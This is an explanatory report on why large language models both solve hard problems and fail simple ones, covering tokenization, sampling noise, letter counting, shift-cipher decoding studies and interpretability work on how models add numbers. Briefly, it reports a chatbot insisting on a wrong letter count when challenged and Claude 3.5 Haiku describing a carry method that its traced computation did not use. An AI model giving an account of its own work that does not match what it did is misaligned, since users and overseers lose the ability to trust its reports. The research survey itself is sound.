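# Noisy, Fuzzy Reasoning in Large Language Models: Why Capable and Embarrassing Behaviour Coexist

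## How a language model produces an answer, and where errors can enter

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It learns to predict the next piece of a text and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof's steps with several computer proof checkers. Two months earlier, a user had asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a recording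 in which the chatbot spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but answered three instead of four.

These were different systems. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running GPT-Live-1, an older model than GPT-6, so the two facts prove little about any single model. But the strongest models also fail easy questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash when the car needs washing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions, some in text and some about pictures. On a single try, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because a question was included only if some model had already failed it. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models beat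 a typical person even on this test.

The models differ from people in which kinds of question they get wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models were weak at counting objects in a picture and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (rank correlation −0.64). *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the common name for this pattern, jagged intelligence. Jaggedness here means strengths and weaknesses distributed very differently from a typical person's. The puzzle is how one kind of mechanism can produce both correct deductions and miscounts.

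### Tokens, probabilities and chance

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number before the text reaches the network. Modern models use a method called byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method builds its vocabulary from frequency. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A common word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several.

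The network passes the tokens it has so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. During training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This favours whatever usually follows, which is often the truth but sometimes only the most familiar thing to write.

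Suppose the text so far is "The number of e's in seventeen is", and the model gives "four" a probability of 0.6, "three" 0.3 and "two" 0.1. Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to these probabilities. In a hundred attempts, about forty answers will be wrong, even though the model gives the correct answer, "four", the highest probability.

A setting called temperature makes sampling more or less random. It raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, which here is the correct answer, "four". But lowering the temperature doesn't help when the model gives a wrong token the highest probability.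 If the model had given "three" 0.6 and "four" 0.3, temperature zero would produce the wrong answer every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would be right about three times in ten.

### Steps written before the answer

Each token comes from one pass through the same stack of layers, which limits how much computation can go into it. A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its final answer. For example, if it writes out "seventeen" one letter at a time with a running count beside each e, the next pass can use the count already in the text instead of working it out again. But every written token is sampled, which adds another chance of error, and an early error becomes input for everything after it.

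Users first obtained chains of reasoning by asking for them. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write long chains. The developers collect problems with checkable answers and have the model generate several chains for each. A verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, marks the results, and training then makes the tokens of successful chains more probable and those of unsuccessful chains less probable. In its basic form, this reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain that reaches the right answer despite a faulty step receives the same reward as a sound one.

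Writing out steps can improve a model's accuracy greatly, but the gain varies widely between tasks. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in families of four: an original and three variants with changed names, clause order or layout. Their strictest score is the chance that a model, asked each of the four questions four times, gets all sixteen answers right. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with its written thinking switched off and 44.7% at high effort. When the researchers cut the larger Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Writing more steps helps a model carry out a procedure, but it helps much less when the model has misread the picture, because the later steps build on the misreading.

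A model can also write out a correct chain of reasoning and still give a wrong answer. The same researchers traced 132 failures, nearly all by small models, to slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct answer step by step and then gave a different final answer. The miscount of "seventeen" follows the same pattern.

### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 users noticed that leading chatbots answered "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The usual explanation, which *From Tokens To Agents* also gives, is that the network receives numbers rather than letters. A tokenizer might cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and replace each piece with a number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's, so the model can only have learned the spelling indirectly, from other text in its training.

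Tokenization makes counting letters harder, but it can't fully explain the errors. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts add up across tokens, so one r in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry" make three. Since the vocabulary is finite, a table of letter counts for every token would be enough to count the letters in any word correctly. A network could therefore count this way, though it remains open whether training ever produces one that does. *CharBench* (2025) tested a range of models on character-level tasks and found an average accuracy of 50.3%. On the counting tasks, performance depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word.

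Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They posed 10,000 letter-counting questions whose correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3, and always took the most probable token. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1". Yet simple classifiers, trained to read the count from the network's internal values, found information about the letters in the early and middle layers. A classifier can extract information that the network never uses, so the researchers also copied internal values from one run into another to see which parts changed the answer. They found components in the last layers that suppressed the correct count. At least in these small models, answering in a single pass with no written steps,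 part of the failure occurs after the model has encoded the letters.

According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models had improved enough by November 2025 to answer the plain "strawberry" question correctly, but they still got slight variations wrong. Gemini failed when the word was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters. The paper's evidence is hand-picked screenshots, so it gives no failure rate.

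The nearest figures for late 2026 come from Kelly and colleagues' tests of mathematical and symbolic tasks, which include reversing and editing strings of characters. On the strict sixteen-answer score for these tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 83.3%. The best reasoning models now handle such tasks reliably at high effort, though a fast voice model can still miscount the letters in a nine-letter word. Most of the remaining errors now involve images, with misperception accounting for about 73% of all wrong answers in the study.

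### Sampling noise, internal noise and systematic error

A wrong count can have several origins, and different remedies work on each.

Sampling noise is variation in answers caused by the random choice of tokens. The test is to resample, which means asking the same question in several fresh conversations and checking whether the answers vary between right and wrong. The conversations must be fresh because earlier answers become part of the text the model is continuing. ChatGPT's voice mode repeated "three" again and again when the user challenged it, but for this reason the repetition is poor evidence of what a new caller would have heard. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that GPT-Live-1 had answered the same question with "two" in July.

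Internal noise is inexactness in the computation that produces the probabilities. A network that has learned only a rough way of counting may put the right number on top for one word and the wrong number for a similar one, with no pattern to the misses. The test is to set the temperature to zero, because any error that survives cannot come from the draw. (Even then an answer occasionally changes between runs. Services process many requests together, rounding can differ with the grouping, and two nearly tied tokens may swap places.)

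A systematic error is a mistake the model makes in the same way each time. The test is to ask again, both in the same words and in slightly different ones, and see whether the same wrong answer comes back. Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to distinguish systematic error from internal noise, because both persist at that setting. The difference appears only across related questions. Kelly and colleagues identified one systematic error, a bias towards the familiar. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed.

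Their study also applied the resampling test on a large scale by asking every question six times. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions a model failed all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. The split varies widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times, so it rarely got the same question right on one try and wrong on another. For the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same two figures were 83.6% and 52.6%.

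If Astra's 2.2% failure rate applied independently to every answer, sixteen in a row would all be right only about 70% of the time. The measured figure is 92.4%, because Astra's failures are concentrated in a few questions.

It is harder to tell whether those repeated failures are internal noise or systematic error. When one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. This suggests internal noise, with the model having the ability but failing on an arbitrary question. But different models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three variants combined. Noise specific to each network would not concentrate failures on the same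 variant. Something about that variant probably misleads all the models or is harder for them all to discern.

### What counts as reasoning

Researchers have mostly sorted failures by task and by breadth. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies them by type of reasoning and type of failure. Reasoning is either embodied, which concerns the physical world, or non-embodied, which is divided into informal (everyday and social judgement) and formal (logic, mathematics and code). Fundamental failures come from the design of the models and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain, and robustness issues appear when a trivial change to a question changes the result. The categories overlap, and the survey often places a weakness in more than one. It treats counting as a fundamental failure and lists tokenization,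 the way models represent position, and the make-up of the training data among the suggested causes. Much of the work it covers tested models from 2023 to 2025, so its statement that robust counting "remains elusive" now fits small and fast models better than the leading ones.

The survey defines human reasoning broadly, as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. Under that definition, recalling a memorised answer might count as reasoning. For studying errors, it is more useful to define reasoning narrowly, as deriving conclusions through steps that depend on one another. An experimenter can check for this dependence by changing an early step and seeing whether the conclusion changes. When ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out four e's and then answered three, the count evidently did not depend on the spelling, so by this definition the answer was not reasoned,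 whatever its form. The definition may not be adequate for a system that works by probabilities, and this report returns to that question after the evidence from particular tasks.

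## Decoding a simple cipher: noise, familiarity and probability in one task

When a model miscounts letters, the cause is usually unclear. It could be noise in the computation or a pull towards a familiar answer. Shift ciphers are useful because researchers can vary these causes separately. A shift cipher encodes a message by replacing every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. Decoding moves every letter back by the same number of places. With a shift of 3, the cipher is called rot-3, short for "rotate by 3", and CAT becomes FDW.

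There are 25 possible shifts, and a person who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 in the same way. For a language model, the shifts may differ in difficulty, which depends on how far each letter has to move, and in familiarity, which depends on how often the shift appears in the training text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Online forums use 13 to hide puzzle hints and spoilers, which makes it more than 100 times as common as 12. But 13 is also the farthest any letter has to move, since a larger shift is quicker to undo by going forward. If a model does better at 13 than at 12, the reason can't be that 13 takes fewer steps.

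Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used this mismatch to investigate what kind of process produces a model's written steps. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest models available. The models' scores are now out of date, but the study is still one of the clearest at separating the causes of error.

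### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the preprint of the paper by McCoy and colleagues, explains why familiarity should matter. Autoregression here means predicting each piece of a text from the pieces before it. The embers are traces that training on this prediction leaves on tasks that seem unrelated to it. Decoding a cipher is such a task, because each encoded message has exactly one correct answer, and how plausible that answer sounds should make no difference.

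The argument uses Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an answer to two other quantities:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bar means "given". P(cipher text | answer) is the fit, or how well the cipher text matches a candidate answer. P(answer) is the prior, or how probable that answer is as text without considering the cipher. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the prior has no influence. A neural network's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose the correct word is "chanted", and the model rates its fit ten times as high as that of "changed", which differs by one letter. If "changed" is fifty times as likely in that sentence, the product favours the wrong word by five to one.

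GPT-4 made this substitution. When McCoy and colleagues encoded a sentence containing "their names were chanted for security reasons", the model decoded "chanted" as "changed". Across a set of sentences altered in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. The effect also appeared in sentences that were not designed to prompt such a substitution. With a shift of 13 and no written steps, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, but only 13% of sentences in which the researchers had replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the word order.

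The choice of shift had an even larger effect. GPT-4 scored at least 50% at shifts 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% at each of the other 22. At a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The Bayesian account also explains such answers. When a model can extract almost nothing from the cipher text, every candidate sentence fits about equally well, so the prior determines which one the model produces.

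### Four hypotheses and the curves they predict

These tests mostly asked for an immediate answer. A chain of thought lets a model decode one letter at a time, which might remove the influence of the prior altogether. Prabhakar and colleagues considered four kinds of process that a model could use when writing such a chain. Each predicts a different curve for accuracy against shift.

Symbolic reasoning applies exact rules. A system working this way would decode every word at every shift, so its accuracy curve would be a flat line at 100%.

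Noisy reasoning follows the same rules, but each operation has some chance of going wrong. Longer shifts need more operations, so accuracy should fall as the shift grows. If the system can only move letters backwards, accuracy should keep falling up to a shift of 25. If it can also move them forwards, a shift of 25 takes a single step, so accuracy should be lowest at 13 and then rise again.

A system that relies on memorisation handles the versions of a task that appeared in its training data and fails on the rest. Its accuracy would spike at a shift of 13, with smaller spikes at 1 and 3, and be very low elsewhere.

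Probabilistic reasoning selects the most probable output given the input, so the prior probability of the answer matters. A system that reasons this way should decode common words more accurately than nonsense at any given shift. Since a model could combine several of these processes, the researchers looked for traces of each.

### The experiment

The researchers built a set of seven-letter strings, each made of a three-letter token followed by a four-letter token, so that differences in tokenization would not be mistaken for differences in difficulty. They used GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to measure how probable each string was after the words "The word is". They then sorted the strings by probability into five bins, from common words such as "mariner" and "paywall" down to strings such as "xcbrouw". They gave GPT-4 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts, a total of 12,500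 encoded words, with the temperature set to zero.

The prompt also varied. The plainest version described the cipher, gave one solved example and asked for the answer. A second showed the example worked out letter by letter. A third supplied a table matching letters to numbers, then decoded each letter by converting it to a number, subtracting the shift and converting the result back. The last presented the whole problem as a sequence of numbers instead of letters.

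With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. Working letter by letter raised its average to 32%. It was nearly perfect on the number sequences, and most of its few failures were answers that ran out of space. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had the core abilities the cipher requires, and therefore that its chain of thought in letters was not pure symbolic reasoning.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the two versions involve slightly different work. The number prompt demonstrates a formula, so each item takes one subtraction, while with the letter prompt the model has to work out for itself how to move along the alphabet. The prompt that converted letters to numbers is a fairer comparison, since it supplied both the formula and the positions of the letters. Accuracy was higher with this prompt than with the letter-by-letter prompt, but it was still highest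 at the most common shifts. Some of the difficulty therefore returns when the answer is a string of letters, which can look more or less like a word. A sequence of numbers has no such familiar form that could lead the model to a wrong answer.

In the letter-by-letter results, accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25, as two-way noisy reasoning predicts. It also peaked at 13, where noise alone predicts the lowest point. Accuracy was much higher for common words than for nonsense. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable, and at a shift of 4 it decoded 53% and 8%. A logistic regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed, found significant effects of the answer's probability, the shift's frequency in web text and the number of steps. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar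 trends.

### When the answer departs from the chain

A written chain lets us check whether the final answer follows from the steps. In this task the model only has to copy the decoded letters in order, but GPT-4 often wrote something else. In an example from Prabhakar and colleagues, the chain spells STAZ and the final answer is STAY. The last letter of the chain is wrong, but the answer is right, because STAY is a word and STAZ isn't.

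They compared chains and answers for 100 of the most probable words and 100 of the least probable at two shifts. The table gives the number of words in each group.

| Shift | Hidden word | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
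| 13 | Nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For common words at a shift of 13, GPT-4 produced only 16 correct chains out of 100 but 70 correct answers. In 55 cases, it wrote at least one wrong letter and still gave the correct word. For nonsense strings at a shift of 4, it decoded all seven letters correctly in 21 cases, then gave a wrong answer in 14 of them. Both results reflect a tendency to answer with common words, even when the decoded letters spell something else.

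GPT-4 decoded the individual letters about equally accurately whether the hidden word was common or nonsense. At a shift of 13, it produced 16 correct chains for common words and 16 for nonsense. At a shift of 4, it produced 26 for common words and 21 for nonsense. Nearly all of the effect of a word's probability on final accuracy therefore arose when the model put the letters together.

Memorisation also affected the results in the table. Among nonsense strings with a faulty chain, GPT-4 recovered the correct answer once in 79 cases at a shift of 4, but 19 times in 84 at a shift of 13. A bias towards real words can't explain those 19 recoveries, since the correct answers weren't real words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model could also decode rot-13 directly, without the chain, because its training data contained so much rot-13 text. Its final answer could then draw on both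 the chain and direct decoding. At a shift of 4, it probably had only the chain to use.

### How much the written letters matter

Because GPT-4 could reach a right answer through a wrong chain, the researchers tested whether the content of the chain mattered. They told the model to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version, they also asked it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Accuracy dropped to about the level of the plain prompt. Without written letters to go on, the model often fell back on words loosely connected with codes and computing, such as "encryption", "Javascript" and even "Instagram".

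The letters do matter, because a chain that spells STAZ leaves very few English words as plausible answers, even though it contains an error. GPT-4 seems to have treated its chain as strong evidence about the answer and combined it with the plausibility of the word, whereas a symbolic system would have copied the result.

GPT-4 did about as well with an incorrect example in the prompt as with a correct one. Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the example's decoded letters with random ones in one test, and in another they described a shift of 13 while demonstrating a shift of 14. GPT-4 evidently took the layout from the example, one letter per line, and had already learned in training what to do on each line.

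### Why temperature zero leaves errors behind

Since the temperature was zero, these errors came from the computation behind the probabilities, the internal noise described in the previous section, and not from the random choice of tokens. Accuracy at a shift of 13 was lower at a temperature of 1, as expected. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 at each of seven positions, it gets the whole word right only 48% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature zero.

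Prabhakar and colleagues picture that computation as a series of hidden steps. The chain has one visible step per letter, but within it the network has to cover the whole distance along the alphabet. By the shorter route, a shift of k takes min(k, 26 − k) moves, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose each move succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One letter then comes out right with probability p raised to the power min(k, 26 − k), and seven letters in a row with probability

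accuracy at shift k = p^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

When each move is correct with probability p = 0.99, accuracy on seven-letter words is 93% for a shift of 1 (seven moves), 75% for a shift of 4 (28 moves) and 43% for a shift of 12 (84 moves). Accuracy rises again beyond a shift of 13, returning to 93% at a shift of 25. A process that is 99% reliable at each move can thus fail on more than half of the words, and the loss grows quickly in tasks with thousands of steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in a later section.

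The formula matches the general shape of GPT-4's curve but fits the chains in the table poorly. About 23% of the chains at a shift of 4 were correct, which corresponds to a p of roughly 0.95. At that p, about 1% of chains at a shift of 13 should have been correct, but 16% were. Practice with rot-13 probably made GPT-4 more reliable on individual letters, as well as giving it a shortcut to the answer. The network may also cover several places of the alphabet at once, which would make errors grow more slowly than the formula assumes.

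Some of the errors also had a pattern that independent slips would not produce. At shifts of 20 to 23, the letters GPT-4 wrote corresponded to shifts that clustered around the intended one and around 26 minus it. To undo a shift of 20, for example, one can move each letter 20 places back or 6 places forward, but GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the two methods and moved it 6 places back. This mistake is harmless at a shift of 13, because moving 13 places in either direction leads to the same letter, which may partly explain the unexpectedly good result there.

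### What changed with newer models

Soon afterwards, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of a reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they gave some of the original *Embers* tasks to a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4 answering directly. Training on reasoning had therefore removed most of the errors on likely sentences and a smaller share of those on unlikely ones.

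The preference for common shifts was harder to see in o1 than in earlier models. When the answer was highly probable, o1 did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, and it did better at 13 only when the answer was less probable. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but disclosed their length, which provides a second measure of difficulty. The model wrote far more tokens for a shift of 12 than for 13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect of probability. o1 could be biased towards probable text as it writes each token, as earlier models were, or it could favour lines of thought that lead to plausible-looking answers.

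GPT-4o, a model without o1's training in long reasoning, showed a similar divide. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, had it decode 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. It got 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts right at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, against 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. They attribute the gap to contamination, meaning that the training data included material from the test or something very like it. The model might, for example, have memorised how certain words look in cipher. That is plausible at a shift of 3, but a shift of 9 is rare online, so a bias towards real words seems the better explanation there.

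Musawi and Lu also asked for a lookup table showing what each letter becomes before the answer. GPT-4o wrote correct tables, but at a shift of 9 only 2% of its answers were right, counting encoding and decoding together. When asked to encode English text with an open-ended prompt, it wrote no steps, and its accuracy at shifts of 6 and 9 was zero.

In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) reran the seven-letter task on 18 models, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. Given only a short description of the task, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of the words, GPT-4o 80% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini between 94% and 98%, depending on its effort setting. At the highest setting, o3-mini missed 10 of the 625 words. More detailed instructions, written by a model that had seen sample questions, raised Llama's score to 66%. When the prompt asked for a strategy before the answer, o3-mini's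 score at high effort fell to 25%, but Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers in the wrong format, so it is weak evidence about decoding ability.

These results show that a reasoning model can decode common words at almost any shift, but not whether the bias towards familiar answers has gone, because Chen and colleagues used only the most probable of the five bins. O3-mini is also old by the standards of late 2026. The nearest current evidence is Kelly and colleagues' study of elementary questions, in which a bias towards the familiar still caused some of the wrong answers.

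Two papers examine the separate causes more directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher to measure the prior itself, by showing small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asking which shift produced them. The strings contain no information about the shift, so any consistent preference among the answers must come from the model. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports failures on an even simpler task, reproducing a string made up of two symbols, such as zeros and ones. Copying involves no rare rule and no arithmetic. Further training on copying did not fix the failure in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so lack of practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation in that case.

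### How far one task can carry the argument

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found related effects of probability and familiarity in many of them, not only in ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. McCoy and colleagues claim that some questions are harder for these models than others that look equally hard to a person. This doesn't mean the models can't answer the harder ones, and GPT-4 did much better in informal trials when it could write and run a program.

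The evidence for noisy steps is narrower, coming mainly from the shape of one curve that a sceptic can explain differently. A network might have learned many small rules, such as "D becomes C", and a limited ability to combine them. Its accuracy would also fall with distance, even without a general procedure for shifting letters. Whether this would count as reasoning is partly a matter of definition, which a later section discusses. The cipher results do count against the simplest sceptical view, that a model can decode only the shifts it has often seen, because that view doesn't predict the recovery in accuracy towards a shift of 25.

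Even the recovery is open to some doubt, because decoding a shift of 25 is the same operation as encoding a shift of 1. Web pages that teach encoding with small shifts may give a model practice at decoding large ones. The regression would not have captured this effect because it counted each shift separately. Rot-13 examples also give practice at both encoding and decoding, since the two are identical at that shift.

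Musawi and Lu point out that the cipher also works with a made-up alphabet, provided the prompt states the order of its letters. A model would have had no practice with any shift in a newly invented order. If its accuracy still fell as the shift approached 13 and rose again as the shift approached 25, noise in the steps would be a much better supported explanation than familiarity.

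## Adding two numbers: approximate and exact methods inside the model

In the cipher task, the evidence for noise came from the model's outputs, mainly from the shape of an accuracy curve. For addition, researchers have also traced how several models compute small sums and can compare the internal steps with correct arithmetic. Models rarely get such sums wrong, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the cipher came as numbers instead of letters. But how a model reaches its right answers also helps explain which sums it gets wrong.

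Almost all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention and blocks of artificial neurons. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the neurons then transform the information at each position. Each neuron combines many inputs into a single number and is active when that number is large.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One was 36 + 59, which the model answers correctly without writing any steps. It uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results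 give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path is exact and works like a memorised addition table for single digits. The size path can be approximate because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 therefore leads to 95, and the model never has to carry a 1. If the estimate were 88, the same process would give 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too low.

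Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so to find these paths the researchers trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate Haiku's neurons using 30 million units called features. A feature is inactive on most text and often responds to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, then drew the strongest influences as a graph.

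The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer to 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 changed it to 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, as one would expect if separate paths produce the tens digit and the last digit.

The method has serious limits. The replacement model imitates Haiku imperfectly, and the differences appear in the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and the examples they published are successes. The interventions are good evidence that Haiku uses these two paths, but it may use others that the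 method missed.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, with no sign of the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to do arithmetic through adjustments to its weights. An explanation written after the answer need not match the calculation, so it is poor evidence of how the model got there. Steps written before the answer, however, can be part of the calculation. If Haiku had first written down the 15 and the carried 1, it could have added in the schoolbook way.

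### Many partial rules, or one rotation

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each narrow down the answer without determining it. They studied four openly available models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They identified the neurons that mattered by copying internal values between calculations. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for correct arithmetic.

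One neuron in that model is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the scores of numbers from 130 to 165, all three would raise the score of only one number, the correct answer 158, even though none of them calculates it. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to simple patterns of this kind.

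Nikankin and colleagues then disabled neurons to test whether the model relied on these patterns. Disabling all the neurons associated with one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the pattern applied, and by less on other questions. Disabling neurons across all the patterns relevant to a question lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of irrelevant ones. The researchers also compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of them does not explain the errors. But those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

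Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, they found that a number's internal representation resembles a position on a straight line combined with positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the point

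(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

which returns to its starting place each time a grows by T. The main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that word for the whole structure.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as on a clock face. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of every number ending in 5. With period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

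The large circle alone could identify any sum below 100, but a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring digits are ten times as far apart, so the last digit stays correct despite a much larger error. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition without the circles by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. They suggest that the circles are a built-in protection against imprecise representations.

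To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers replaced its representation of the first number with the fitted helix. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. They could not find the exact step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which they think probably uses other methods as well.

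These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and it also responds to a position on the period-10 circle. Haiku's two paths fit either description. Zhou, Fu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), that blocks of neurons mainly approximate the size of an answer while attention mainly computes properties such as whether it is even. That finding also fits either description. The disagreement is over whether the parts add up to a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of a larger and less orderly collection.

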